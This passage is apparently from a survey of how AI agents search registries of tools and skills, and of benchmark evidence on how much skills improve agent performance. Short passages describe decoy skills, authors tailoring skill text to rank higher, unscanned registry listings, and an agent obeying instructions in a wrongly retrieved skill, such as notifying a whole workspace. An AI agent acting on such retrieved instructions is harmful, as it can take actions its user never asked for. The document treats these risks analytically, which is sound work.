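The lesson about changes after review applies only partly to skills. An installed skill stays the same until someone updates it, so in that respect it is safer than a plugin, whose behaviour depended on a remote server. But a skill has the same weakness as a plugin when it relies on outside pages or an MCP server, or when an agent reads it from the network without installing it.

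A ChatGPT plugin's code ran on its developer's server, so most of the danger lay in the data that ChatGPT sent out and the text that came back. But a skill's scripts can run on the user's computer, with whatever access the agent has there. OpenAI could also end all plugin conversations at once, as it did in April 2024, whereas a registry that delists a skill can't stop the copies that agents have already installed from working.

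## How agents search registries of thousands of tools and skills

ChatGPT users could enable at most three plugins at once, so the model could read every description before choosing one. With thousands of tools, the descriptions take up too much of the model's context (the text it can process at once) and make a wrong choice more likely.

Tool descriptions use many tokens even in modest setups. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (November 2025) reports that five common MCP servers with 58 tools between them used about 55,000 tokens before the user had typed anything. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (Saha, Wang and Manoharan, 2026) describes a larger case at the payments company PayPal, where the descriptions of more than 2,000 tools on internal servers filled 140,200 tokens, about 70% of the model's context.

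Anthropic's current guide to its tool search feature, *Tool search tool*, warns that Claude picks tools less accurately once it has more than 30 to 50 of them. Many of the mistakes come from similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`. Accuracy also falls as the number of skills grows. *The Router Within* (2026) cites research in which the decline was logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of the number of skills lowered accuracy by about the same amount.

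The usual remedy is to keep most descriptions out of the context and give the model a search function, so that it reads only the few candidates the search returns.

### One query, five methods

PayPal tested its search with the query "send a Slack message to a channel". PayPal has no Slack server, because its staff use Microsoft Teams, so the correct result is a tool named `teams_send_message`.

**Keyword search** scores each description by the words it shares with the query. The standard formula, BM25, gives rare words more weight and corrects for length. Saha and colleagues report that BM25 found nothing for this query because no description contained "Slack". That is a little surprising, since BM25 would normally count a match on "message" too.

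**Embedding search** compares texts by meaning. A separate model turns each description into a vector, a list of numbers (3,072 of them at PayPal), so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The system also turns the query into a vector and returns the tools whose vectors are closest to it. This found the Teams tool because sending a message to a channel means much the same in both products. Embedding search is less dependable for exact names, such as `create_pull_request`, which keyword search handles well.

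**Hybrid ranking** runs both the keyword and embedding searches and merges their lists. In PayPal's version, a tool gets 1/(60 + rank) points from each list it appears in. The Teams tool came first in the embedding list and the keyword list was empty, so its score of 1/61, or about 0.016, was enough to rank first. When both lists have results, a tool that came second by keywords and tenth by embeddings would get 1/62 + 1/70, or about 0.030, and would beat a tool that came first in one list but was missing from the other.

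Merging keyword and embedding search doesn't always help. In *Dynamic ReAct*, Gaurav, Akarsh and colleagues (2025) added BM25, a keyword-ranking method, to an embedding search. The right tools then appeared in the top ten more often (72% instead of 68%) but in the top five less often (56% instead of 60%). The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests a test of about 25 queries, so each change may come down to a single query.

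**Routing** first picks a server and then a tool on it. For the Slack query, the system would look for a server that handles workplace messaging and then for a tool there that posts to a channel. One formula for combining the two similarities is

score = (server × tool) × max(server, tool).

If the server matches at 0.8 and the tool at 0.6, the score is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.384. Two matches of 0.7 give 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, so the formula ranks a tool with one strong match above a tool with two middling ones. Gaurav and colleagues also tried a separate step for finding the right application. It required an extra call and added little accuracy, because the model could put the application's name in its query.

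With **rewriting**, the agent writes its own search queries. When a request needs two tools, a search on its full text may find only one of them. Gaurav and colleagues saw this when a request to monitor Twitter mentions and list them in Google Sheets returned only Twitter tools. When the model wrote one query about Twitter and another about spreadsheets, it found tools for both. The agent can also reword a query that returns poor results, for example by replacing "Slack" with "team chat".

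Agents sometimes search when they don't need to. Gaurav and colleagues' agent kept looking for specialised tools for generic jobs, such as making a table, and often found none. The team fixed this by making a table tool and a web search tool permanently available.

### Recall at k

Researchers usually score a search by recall at k, the share of the needed tools that appear in the first k results, averaged over all queries. The incident request above needs two tools. If the first five results include the Teams tool but not the incident tool, recall at 5 for that request is 0.5. If a second request needs one tool and it appears in the first five results, recall at 5 for that request is 1, and the average over both is 0.75.

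Another common score, the hit rate at k, is the share of queries with at least one right tool in the first k results. PayPal's search had a hit rate at 5 of 95.6%, or 43 of 45 queries. Saha and colleagues left out four other queries because PayPal had no tool for them. Excluding them is fair when measuring a search engine, but an agent doesn't know in advance which searches have no suitable tool, and it may choose the nearest match.

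### Models that request what they lack

*MCP-Zero* (Fei, Zheng and Feng, 2025) describes a system built around routing and rewriting. The system prompts the model to write a short request when it can't do a task with its own knowledge. The request has two fields, one for the kind of server the model needs and one for the operation. The system compares the first field with server descriptions and the second with tool descriptions, using the formula above, and adds the best match to the context. A model asked to debug a file might first request a tool for reading files, then one for editing code, and finally one for running commands. If a tool is unsuitable, the model can reword its request.

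The MCP-Zero paper uses a dataset of 308 servers with 2,797 tools, drawn from a list that the Model Context Protocol project kept on GitHub. Loading all of the tool descriptions would take about 248,000 tokens. In the accuracy test, models had to find one target tool in collections of up to 2,797. Compared with loading every description, the MCP-Zero method made Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash considerably more accurate, but it didn't improve GPT-4.1, which already did well with every tool in its context.

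In a smaller test with 48 tools and no server stage, searching with the user's words ranked the right tool first 72% of the time, while searching with the model's own request did so 95% to 97% of the time, depending on the model. When all 48 tools were in the context instead, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose correctly 69% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 95%. For GPT-4.1, the main benefit of searching was therefore a shorter prompt, with 111 tokens instead of about 6,300.

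Anthropic released its Tool Search Tool in November 2025. Developers mark some tools as deferred, and Claude sees those only after searching for them. In Anthropic's example, a setup with more than 50 tools used about 77,000 tokens before any work began. With search, the total fell to about 8,700 tokens, including about 500 for the search tool and 3,000 for the three to five tools that Claude found.

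In an internal test with large tool libraries, search raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 79.5% to 88.1% and the older Opus 4's from 49% to 74%. The announcement doesn't give the number of tools or describe the tasks, so it is hard to predict how much search would help elsewhere. Opus 4.5, the stronger model, gained less, as GPT-4.1 did with MCP-Zero, perhaps because stronger models are less confused by a long list of tools.

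Both built-in searches match words. In one, Claude writes a text pattern such as `.*weather.*`, and in the other it writes a BM25 query. A search for "slack" in PayPal's catalogue would therefore probably fail, but Claude could then search for "message". Developers can also supply their own embedding search.

### Larger collections and harder tasks

Finding the right tool is only part of a task, so newer tests also check whether the agent completes it. *LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models 95 everyday tasks and let them search 527 tools on 70 servers. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 79% of the tasks, while most of the models completed 30% to 50%. A language model graded the results, and its grades matched those of human graders about four times in five.

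Mo and colleagues had people examine the failed runs of the two Claude models. In nearly half, the agent's query was sensible, but the search missed a suitable tool. For example, a search for a tool to convert a YouTube video to MP3 could miss a downloader described as able to "extract audio tracks". Claude Sonnet 4's success rate fell to 64% when the search returned one tool instead of five, but returning ten tools was no better than returning five.

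*SING* (Shi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) searched a much larger collection of 7,471 tools on 779 servers. Before any search, a language model invents requests that each tool could serve and reduces them to short goals. The system then links tools that share a goal or that would work together in a longer task. At search time, it follows these links from the goals in the agent's request, so it can find a tool whose description doesn't match the request well.

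Shi and colleagues took tasks from three benchmarks and ran each search twice, once over only that benchmark's own servers and once over the full collection. The table shows recall at 5, counting servers rather than tools.

| Tasks from | MCP-Zero, benchmark's own servers | MCP-Zero, all 779 servers | SING, benchmark's own servers | SING, all 779 servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Bench | 94.9% | 79.0% | 99.4% | 90.2% |
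| MCP-Universe | 86.1% | 43.4% | 91.2% | 54.4% |
| MCP-Atlas | 52.6% | 19.9% | 59.0% | 31.7% |

(Shi and colleagues define recall at 5 as finding at least one needed server, but their numbers only make sense as the average share of needed servers found. On MCP-Bench's own servers, SING's first result was always a right one, which would make recall 100% under their definition.)

SING did better than MCP-Zero throughout, but both were much less accurate when searching the full collection. Missing a server that the benchmark's makers intended agents to use doesn't always matter, because another may do the same job. On MCP-Universe, agents using SING over the full collection completed 45% of tasks, compared with 40% for agents given exactly the intended servers. On MCP-Atlas, however, agents using SING completed only 40% of tasks, compared with 65% for agents given the intended servers.

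### Searching for skills

Skills are longer than tool descriptions and overlap more often. *SkillRouter* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested search over about 80,000 skills, using 75 tasks for which experts had identified the right skills. A small embedding model picks 20 candidates, then a second small model reads each one alongside the task and ranks them. This system ranked a right skill first for 74% of tasks, compared with 68% for the best untuned system, which was 13 times larger.

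Zheng and colleagues found that search is much more accurate when it reads the body of each skill as well as its name and description. When they hid the bodies, accuracy fell by 37 to 44 percentage points, and the best untuned system dropped from 68% to 24%. The median description was 21 words long and the median body 704, so descriptions leave out much of what distinguishes similar skills. Richer descriptions, which a language model wrote from the bodies of the correct skills, recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

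An agent that chooses skills using only their names and descriptions is at a disadvantage. A search engine can index each skill's full text, so it may assess relevance more accurately than the agent can.

In *SkillRet*, Kang, Cho and Kim (2026) built a larger test with 6,006 skills and 4,392 requests. Recall at 10 was 59% for BM25, 76% for the best general-purpose embedding model and 93% for a model they trained on similar requests. Requests that needed several skills were much harder. When a request needed three, one untrained embedding model found the full set 1.8% of the time, and a trained version of the same model found it 42% of the time.

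A language model wrote SkillRet's requests from the skills' names and descriptions, so the right skill is probably easier to find than it would be with real users' requests. *SkillRep* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a harder request, which asks for the number of positive real zeros of a polynomial. It needs a skill called Descartes' Rule of Signs, but the request doesn't name the rule and the skill doesn't mention that polynomial.

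Sun and colleagues have a language model describe the skill that would solve the problem, then search for similar ones. In a search of 111,247 skills from 62 public registries, this raised recall at 10 from 85.5% to 89.6%. *Imagine Before Acting* (2026) adds a similar method to the smaller of SkillRet's two trained models. The method improved recall at 10 by 8.7 percentage points on one benchmark but by only 0.2 on SkillRet's own benchmark, where requests already resemble the skills.

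High scores on one collection may not carry over to another. In Sun and colleagues' tests, SkillRet's smaller model had 87% recall at 10 on SkillRet's own requests but only 67% on the 111,247 skills. SkillRouter's first stage, without the second model that reorders its results, reached 45% there, below BM25's 62%. Sun and colleagues were promoting a competitor, but such a drop is plausible for models trained on one style of request.

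Better search also doesn't guarantee better results. Zheng and colleagues ran four coding agents on their 75 tasks. The average success rate was 15% without skills, 28% with the top skill from their search and 33% with the correct skills. Kang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 retrieved skills for 80 command-line tasks. Its success rate rose only from 65.5% to 65.8%, although the average cost fell by about 10%.

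### Supplied catalogues and open registries

Most published accuracy figures come from collections that somebody fixed or cleaned in advance. In the clearest case, Anthropic's Tool Search Tool, the developer must send the definition of every tool with each request, up to 10,000 deferred tools, and Claude can't find anything outside that list. At PayPal, an administrator approves each server before its tools become searchable.

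Researchers drew their collections from public sources but removed much of what an agent would find there. Mo and colleagues cut 5,588 server configurations to 70, mainly by excluding those that needed an account key. Shi and colleagues dropped almost a third of their servers, many because they wouldn't run reliably or needed private accounts. Sun and colleagues deleted near-copies of each correct skill.

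This cleaning makes sense because a test should not mark a search wrong for returning an equally good copy of the expected skill. When Kang and colleagues merged equivalent skills, every system's score rose. On a live registry, though, some near-copies are out of date or come from a stranger who has changed a line. Recall at 5 measures only whether the right skill is among the first five results, so it can be perfect even when the other four are malicious.

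Zheng and colleagues came closest to testing deliberate attempts to confuse the search. They added 780 invented skills that looked relevant but did something else, such as a subtitle synchroniser beside a transcription skill. The share of searches in which their system ranked a correct skill first fell from 76% to 72%. The decoys made up only 1% of the collection, and they were designed to resemble the correct skills rather than to rank first. Skill authors who want installs can tailor their text to the search engine, as Expedia did for ChatGPT in 2023, but none of these tests measures how well that works.

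The official MCP Registry checks who published a server but does little to check whether it is safe. The Model Context Protocol project opened the registry as a preview in September 2025, mainly as a common source for other registries and marketplaces. It stores information about servers and where to get them, while the code stays on package sites such as npm or on the publisher's own machines. To publish under a name beginning `io.github.alice`, a person must log in to GitHub as alice, and a company that wants to use its domain name must prove that it controls the domain. The registry also checks that a listed package names the same server, to stop publishers from claiming each other's packages.

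These checks make impersonation harder, but at launch the registry did not scan code for security problems. It left that to the package sites and the marketplaces that copy its listings. Its maintainers can remove spam and malicious servers after someone reports them. An agent that finds a server there can therefore be fairly confident about which account published it, but still has to judge whether to trust that account.

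### What a wrong result can do

Most of the methods above come from document search, but a wrong result is more serious when it is a skill. An irrelevant document usually just gives the model some useless facts. *Field-Aware Agent Skill Retrieval* (Goulart, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an irrelevant skill can contain plausible instructions that the agent then follows. If the skill includes scripts, the agent may run those too.

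Suppose an agent searches for a way to post to one channel and retrieves a skill for company-wide announcements, which says to notify every member of the workspace. The agent may send the message to everyone, because it treats the sentence as a step in the procedure it looked up. If it had found the same sentence in a staff handbook, it might have quoted or ignored it. A retrieved tool falls between the two, since it normally does nothing until the agent calls it, although its description can also influence the model.

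An agent has a chance to reject a bad match if it sees the search results before loading them. Gaurav and colleagues' agent sees a list of tools and then loads the ones it wants, usually fewer than five. Some systems for skills leave out this step. In the experiments in *Skill Following* (2026), the full text of the top three skills enters the agent's context as soon as it searches. In Kang and colleagues' command-line test, even the search was automatic. The harness searched whenever a prompt arrived and inserted up to three skills that passed a similarity threshold.

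## How much a well-chosen skill improves an agent

An agent may gain little from the right skill if its model already knows the procedure or can't carry it out. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the gain on 87 tasks in eight fields. People selected the agents' skills for each task, so the results don't show whether an agent could have found those skills itself.

### The SkillsBench experiment

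The tasks were chosen from 400 that 142 contributors submitted. In one, the agent has to find flood-risk stations in US river data, and in another it has to compare a hedge fund's holdings using the fund's regulatory filings. A specialist would need one to four hours for most tasks and longer for about a third. Each task runs in its own isolated software environment, where a fixed test program marks the result as pass or fail.

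Li and colleagues tested 18 pairs of model and harness. Each pair attempted every task three times with the skills available and three times without them. Nothing else changed between the two conditions, so an easier task or a stronger model can't explain a difference in results. The instructions never mentioned the skills, so the agent had to decide from their descriptions whether to load one. Depending on the pair, agents opened a supplied skill in 46% to 99% of runs.

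The benchmark's leakage rules ban skills that include a task's file names, constants, expected outputs or exact solution commands, because a skill that contained the answer would make the comparison worthless. Each skill must also apply to a whole class of problems. An automated checker and human reviewers enforced these rules.

The mean pass rate rose from 33.9% without skills to 50.5% with them, a gain of 16.6 percentage points. Every pair of model and harness improved, with gains ranging from 4.1 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in the OpenHands harness to 25.7 points for GLM 5.1 in the same harness.

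A model that already passes most tasks has less room to improve, so Li and colleagues also report the normalised gain, which is the share of the possible improvement that the skills achieved:

normalised gain = (pass rate with skills − pass rate without) / (100% − pass rate without)

In OpenHands, GPT-5.5 went from 51.5% to 67.3%. It gained 15.8 of a possible 48.5 points, so its normalised gain was 32.6%. MiniMax M2.7 gained slightly more points, going from 18.1% to 34.9%, but its normalised gain was only 20.5% because it could have gained 81.9. The mean normalised gain over all 18 pairs was 25.5%.

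Later studies using the same benchmark also found gains. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, ran the 87 tasks with nine combinations of model and harness, and skills raised the pass rate by 4.6 to 19.5 points. Unlike Li and colleagues, they told agents to use the skills. Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill^∞*, tested a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, on 83 of the tasks. Its pass rate rose from 45.5% to 56.4% with skills.

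A few tasks account for much of the average gain. In Li and colleagues' data, the ten tasks that benefited most improved by an average of 67 points, while the other 77 improved by an average of about 10.

### Gains by field

| Field | Gain (points) | Without skills | With skills | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 | 42.0% | 70.8% | 14 |
| Media and content production | 24.1 | 23.3% | 47.4% | 5 |
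| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 29.5% | 48.4% | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 15.7 | 23.9% | 39.6% | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 19.1% | 33.3% | 9 |
| Office work | 12.6 | 40.5% | 53.0% | 14 |
| Software engineering | 11.6 | 37.6% | 49.2% | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 45.7% | 55.4% | 8 |

Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to training data, which include so much code and mathematics that a skill in those fields often repeats what the model has already learned. Specialised scientific and media procedures are rarer in the data, so a skill for them is more likely to supply a missing step. In the flood-risk task, agents without the skill improvised their own statistics and passed 1.9% of the time. The skill named the method that US government hydrologists use, the log-Pearson type III distribution, and showed how to apply it. With the skill, agents passed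 68.5% of the time. The models' training data probably included that distribution, but without the skill the agents didn't recognise that this task called for it.

This explanation is plausible, though Li and colleagues didn't measure what the training data contained. Lower starting pass rates can't explain the larger gains by themselves, since natural science started from a higher pass rate than software engineering and gained more than twice as much. But a task's field only roughly indicates what a model knows. The largest gain on any task was in software engineering, where a skill for simulating a language model's cache raised the pass rate from 1.9% to 94.4%.

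The cybersecurity figure is especially fragile because the whole gain comes from two of the seven tasks. Scores rose by 81.5 points on detecting intrusions and 59.3 points on auditing software dependencies, while the average over the other five tasks fell slightly. Those two tasks are defensive, which matters to anyone using the figure to assess dangerous capabilities.

### Tasks that got worse

Skills lowered the average pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. The largest fall was 7.4 points, or four runs out of 54, so some of these losses may be chance. When Li and colleagues compared records of runs with and without skills, they found three recurring causes:

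- The skill prescribed a more elaborate method than the task needed.
- The skill displaced a better approach that the model would have chosen by default.
- The skill sent the agent to software that it couldn't debug.

In Cheng and colleagues' tests on an exam-scheduling task, DeepSeek V4 Flash in the Codex harness passed all three runs without the supplied skills and ran out of time in all three with them. The skills favoured integer programming, an exact but computationally demanding optimisation method, although the task also allowed quicker approximate methods. With the same skills and harness, GPT-5.5 passed every time. In one run its solver stopped, and it switched to an approximate method.

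Cheng and colleagues found that on 32 of the 87 tasks, the same skills helped some combinations of model and harness and hurt others. Each condition had three runs, so chance must account for part of the variation. But the exam case shows that a sound skill can still be too hard for a particular agent to follow.

Longer skills also helped less. In Li and colleagues' data, tasks with the shortest skill documents gained 19.0 points, while the five tasks with the longest gained 0.7.

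### Skills that models write for themselves

If a model could write an equally good skill for itself, finding one in a registry would save time but not make the agent more capable. Li and colleagues tested this with three of their pairs. In one session, the model studied the task and wrote skills for it, using Anthropic's guide to writing skills. A fresh session then attempted the task with only those skills.

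| Model and harness | No skills | Self-written skills | Supplied skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Skills from an outside author raised the pass rate by 18.2 to 24.8 points, while skills the models wrote themselves lowered it by 8.1 to 11.5 points.

Part of the loss came from the experiment's set-up, however. In ten of twelve Codex and Gemini runs that Li and colleagues examined, the agent never looked at the skills it had been given. In some Claude Code runs, writing the skill used up effort that should have gone into the task. Bad advice did harm in other cases. For a task about the mass of a scanned object, the model wrote a skill that insisted the measurements were in millimetres, and the resulting answers were wrong by a factor of a thousand.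 The supplied skill warned against exactly that assumption. (Li and colleagues later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading too.)

*How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence for the outside author's contribution. In the study, six models rewrote expert skills 30 times, with instructions to improve them but no test results to learn from. The mean pass rate on SkillsBench fell from 40.2% to 25.7%.

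To find out what was lost in the rewriting, Guo and colleagues also had each model write ten skills on the same topic without seeing the expert's version, then checked which of the expert's points appeared in them. Across three benchmarks, 84% of the points that appeared in all ten skills survived the rewriting, compared with 23% of those that appeared in none.

Restoring the lost content that the model never wrote on its own raised the SkillsBench pass rate to 34.5%, while restoring the other lost content raised it only to 30.1%. Restoring everything raised it to 35.8%, barely more than the first group alone, so the gain doesn't seem to come from the amount of text. Much of an expert skill's value therefore comes from content the model wouldn't have thought to write.

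Models can write good skills when they can check whether the skills work. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, GPT-6 Luna had a pass rate of 42.9% with skills it wrote unaided, slightly below its rate with no skills. When it could revise its skills using automatic test results, the rate rose to 60.7%, above the 56.4% it reached with skills that people had selected. In cybersecurity, however, the selected skills gave 68.6%, while the revised ones gave 51.4%, the same as no skills.

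*MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) reports a similar overall result. Its agent scored 85.2% with skills it had created, 81.2% with human-created skills and 74.9% with none. The comparison covers only the 47 tasks for which the agent had created a skill, so it may favour the agent's own skills.

Test results can therefore partly replace an outside author, because they give the model information it didn't have when it wrote the skill. An agent halfway through a user's task often has no reliable test to learn from, and in that case a skill written by someone else could still add something the agent can't produce itself.

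### Weaker models with skills and stronger models without

Li and colleagues say that a smaller model with skills can match a larger one without them. Their results support this for some pairs of models. All the models below ran in OpenHands.

| Weaker model, with skills | Stronger model, without skills | Stronger model, with skills |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1: 58.4% | GPT-5.5: 51.5% | 67.3% |
| MiniMax M2.7: 34.9% | MiniMax M3: 29.7% | 53.0% |
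| Claude Sonnet 4.6: 47.2% | Claude Opus 4.8: 45.7% | 54.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini: 41.4% | GPT-5.5: 51.5% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite: 20.1% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 33.8% | 52.8% |

Each score is uncertain by about five or six points, so "match" is fair for the top three rows, but "beat" would be too strong. In the bottom two, skills didn't close the gap. A model needs some competence to benefit from written advice. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the weakest model in the study, opened its skills least often, and when it did, it passed only 30% of the runs.

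The comparison also tests the stronger model without skills, although that model could load them too in practice. When both models had skills, the stronger one did better in every row.

*Learning by Doing* (2026) compares giving a model skills with letting it reason for longer. The skills came from records of tasks that agents had completed successfully. Three small models were each tested on three benchmarks. In six of the nine comparisons, the model did better with skills at its lowest effort setting than without skills at maximum effort. On one benchmark of business tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed 56.8% with skills, ahead of the study's "teacher" model at 52.8%. On another benchmark, it scored 50.8% with skills, behind the teacher's 57.2%.

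### Whether the skills fit the tasks too closely

The obvious objection to SkillsBench is that people wrote the skills with these tasks in mind. *SkillsBench Review*, a critique of an earlier version with 84 tasks, gives the example of the hedge-fund task, which asks about changes between the second and third quarters of 2025. The skill includes a script for comparing holdings between those same two quarters. In every case the reviewers checked, the same person had submitted both the task and its skill. The reviewers concluded that the average gain may be an upper bound.

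Li and colleagues respond that contributors had to draw on public skills or earlier experience and write the skills independently of the benchmark, and that the leakage rules excluded answers to particular tasks. The hedge-fund script suggests that these safeguards didn't catch everything, although a skill can be tailored to a task without giving away the answer. Li and colleagues also concede that their skills represent "an optimistic scenario". The benchmark's skills averaged 10.1 on their 12-point quality scale, while public skills in general averaged 6.2.

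The choice of tasks behind the 16.6-point average also favours skills. Contributors had to confirm that skills made their task significantly easier, and reviewers rejected tasks that showed no measurable difference.

Cheng and colleagues' study allows a rough check on the fit between skill and task. For the 23 tasks that came with a single skill, the researchers also tried skills by other authors from public marketplaces. A language model ranked these skills by relevance to the task.

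| Model and harness | No skill | Benchmark's skill | Top-ranked marketplace skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 36.2% | 49.3% | 42.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenClaw | 29.0% | 44.9% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B in OpenCode | 17.4% | 18.8% | 14.5% |

For GPT-5.5, the marketplace skill gave a little under half of the gain from the benchmark's own skill, and for DeepSeek about three-quarters. Each figure comes from only 69 runs. The benchmark's skill could have done better because it fit the task more closely or because it was better written, and this test can't separate the two. But the result suggests that tailoring doesn't account for all of the benefit of skills.

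### Ordinary software skills

The results are much less encouraging for public software-engineering skills. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 98 such skills with a real code repository. A language model wrote ten tasks for each skill, based on the skill's stated purpose. Four combinations of model and harness attempted every task once with the skill and once without, which gave 3,920 pairs of runs.

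On average, agents passed 76.6% of the checks without the skill and 76.9% with it. Han and colleagues found a statistically significant benefit for four skills, significant harm for two and no detectable effect for the other 92. At the 5% threshold they used, about five of 98 useless skills would appear to have an effect by chance, so some of those six effects may not be real.

The skill for Viper, a library that manages a program's settings, probably did help. Agents scored 17.7 points higher with it, and there is a clear reason for the gain. The tasks expected agents to use Viper, and every agent with the skill did. Half of the agents without it wrote their own replacement, which often failed the checks.

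Harm usually came from an agent copying a skill's template too faithfully. In one task, the agent had to put four files in a folder named `ci`. It followed the skill's template, which used a different folder, and its score fell from 100% to 12.5%.

Agents already passed most of the checks without help, but that doesn't fully explain the tiny average gain. Among the skills with no detectable effect, 35 had a baseline below 80%, and 20 of those changed the score by less than two points. The researchers loaded each skill at the start of the run, so agents didn't overlook them. The more likely reasons are that the models already had most of the knowledge in the skills, and that detailed task descriptions supplied much of the rest. SkillsBench found a gain of 11.6 points in software engineering, but it used better-than-average skills and tasks selected to benefit from them. Han and colleagues'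 result is probably the better guide to a typical public coding skill.

### Measuring one skill

A benchmark average can't tell a user whether a particular skill is worth installing. ACES, the method behind the Skill Lift score in NVIDIA's *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents*, published in August 2026, is meant to answer that question. It scores each run from 0 to 1 on six measures, including safety, efficiency and whether the agent achieved the goal, and averages the differences:

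Skill Lift = mean over the measures of (score with the skill − score without it)

ACES holds the other skills fixed, and these can include decoys, so the comparison separates the effect of the target skill from the general effect of having any skills.

Over 947 pairs of runs with 58 skills, the mean score rose from 0.533 without the skill to 0.746 with it, a Skill Lift of 0.213. Some of this gain is almost automatic, because one of the measures checks whether the agent read the expected skill, which an agent without the skill can't do. The score for achieving the goal, which is more informative, rose from 0.472 to 0.689. Language models assigned that score on tasks that the skills' authors could write themselves, so it isn't directly comparable with a SkillsBench pass rate.

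The study also found almost no correlation between Skill Lift and scores from quality checks on a skill's text. A skill's effect can change with the model. When the researchers switched to GPT-5.5 and kept the same harness, the agent did much better without skills than it had with the previous model, so the skills added less. A measurement made with one model may therefore overstate how much the same skill helps that model's successor.

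## What remains of the gain when the agent must find the skill itself

The average gain of 16.6 points in SkillsBench came from skills that people had chosen for each task. An agent that searches a registry has to make that choice itself, and the best skill it finds may have been written for a different task. Skills the agent chooses could therefore add much less.

Liu, Ji and colleagues measured the difference in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (April 2026). They collected public skills through skills.sh and another directory, and had 34,198 left after removing duplicates and anything without a permissive licence. They then ran 84 SkillsBench tasks, three times each, under six conditions. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. The "right" skills are the ones that came with the task.

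| Condition | Pass rate | Gain over no skills (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Right skills supplied, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4% | 20.0 |
| Right skills supplied, agent decides whether to load them | 51.2% | 15.8 |
| The same, with distracting skills added | 43.5% | 8.1 |
| Agent searches a collection that includes the right skills | 40.1% | 4.7 |
| Agent searches a collection without the right skills | 38.4% | 3.0 |
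| No skills | 35.4% | – |

In the two search conditions, the agent could reword its queries and read candidate skills in full, and it ended up with five skills for the task. The search was still easier in some ways than in ordinary use, where an agent has to think of looking for skills itself. The researchers told this agent to look, and they had already downloaded the collection, so it didn't have to install anything or get approval.

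### Selection, retrieval and adaptation

Liu and colleagues divide the loss into three parts. One is selection, which means recognising which of the available skills are worth loading. Selection explains the fall from 55.4% to 43.5%, because the right skills were available throughout. Claude loaded all the right skills in 49% of runs when no others were present, and in 31% when there were distractors.

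Retrieval means getting the right skills to the agent. The best search method put 65.5% of them in the first five results, so about a third never reached the agent, which lowered Claude's pass rate by another 3.4 points. Adaptation means making use of a skill that somebody wrote for another purpose. When Liu and colleagues removed the right skills from the collection, the pass rate fell by a further 1.7 points, and Claude loaded a skill in only 16% of runs.

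On these figures, Claude lost 11.9 of its 20 points to selection, far more than to retrieval and adaptation together. But the split depends on the order of the conditions. Claude was already getting little from the right skills by the time they were removed from the collection, so removing them could not lower its score much.

Two weaker models lost their gains at different stages. Kimi K2.5's pass rate was about the same when it chose which skills to load (38.9%) as when it had to load them all (38.5%). The rate was still 33.5% when the model had to search for skills, but fell to 19.8% when the collection lacked the right ones. Qwen3.5 lost about seven percentage points each to selection, retrieval and adaptation, and ended at 19.7%.

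Kimi finished 2.0 points below its no-skills score of 21.8%, and Qwen finished 0.8 points below its no-skills score of 20.5%. Liu and colleagues think weaker models waste effort on unsuitable skills that a stronger model would ignore. That may be true, but differences this small over about 250 runs could easily be chance, so it is safer to conclude that neither model benefited from its search.

When the right skills were in the collection, Claude, the strongest model, kept 30% of the gain it had made when skills were supplied, compared with 56% for Qwen and 68% for Kimi. Claude loaded skills in 44% of runs, while the other two did so in about two-thirds. Each model ran in a different harness, which may explain some of these differences.

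### Rewriting what the search finds

Liu and colleagues got a more encouraging result on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks not designed with skills in mind. Claude passed 57.7% of the tasks without skills, 61.4% with skills it found in the same collection, and 65.5% when it first rewrote those skills for the task.

To rewrite the skills, the agent attempts the task while consulting them and judges its own result without access to the test program. It then writes new skills that keep what helped, correct what was wrong and add what was missing. One task was to split an AI model's calculations across several processors. Claude had found one skill on dividing the model's weights and another on writing custom gradient steps, but it loaded only the first and failed. After it merged the two into a new skill, its solution passed every test.

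Rewriting includes a practice attempt, and Liu and colleagues didn't test an agent that had the practice without the skills. Some of the extra 4.1 points may therefore come from trying twice. Their SkillsBench results suggest that practice alone isn't enough, though. Rewriting raised Claude from 40.1% to 48.2% when the collection included the right skills, but Claude went from 38.4% to 37.9% when it had the same chance to practise without them. Liu and colleagues conclude that rewriting increases the value of good skills but can't replace missing ones. Rewriting also lowered Kimi's score from 33.5% to 26.7%, even though the collection included the right skills.

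The smaller gain, from search without rewriting, is less certain because Kang and colleagues' automatic search added only 0.3 points for the same Claude model on 80 command-line tasks.

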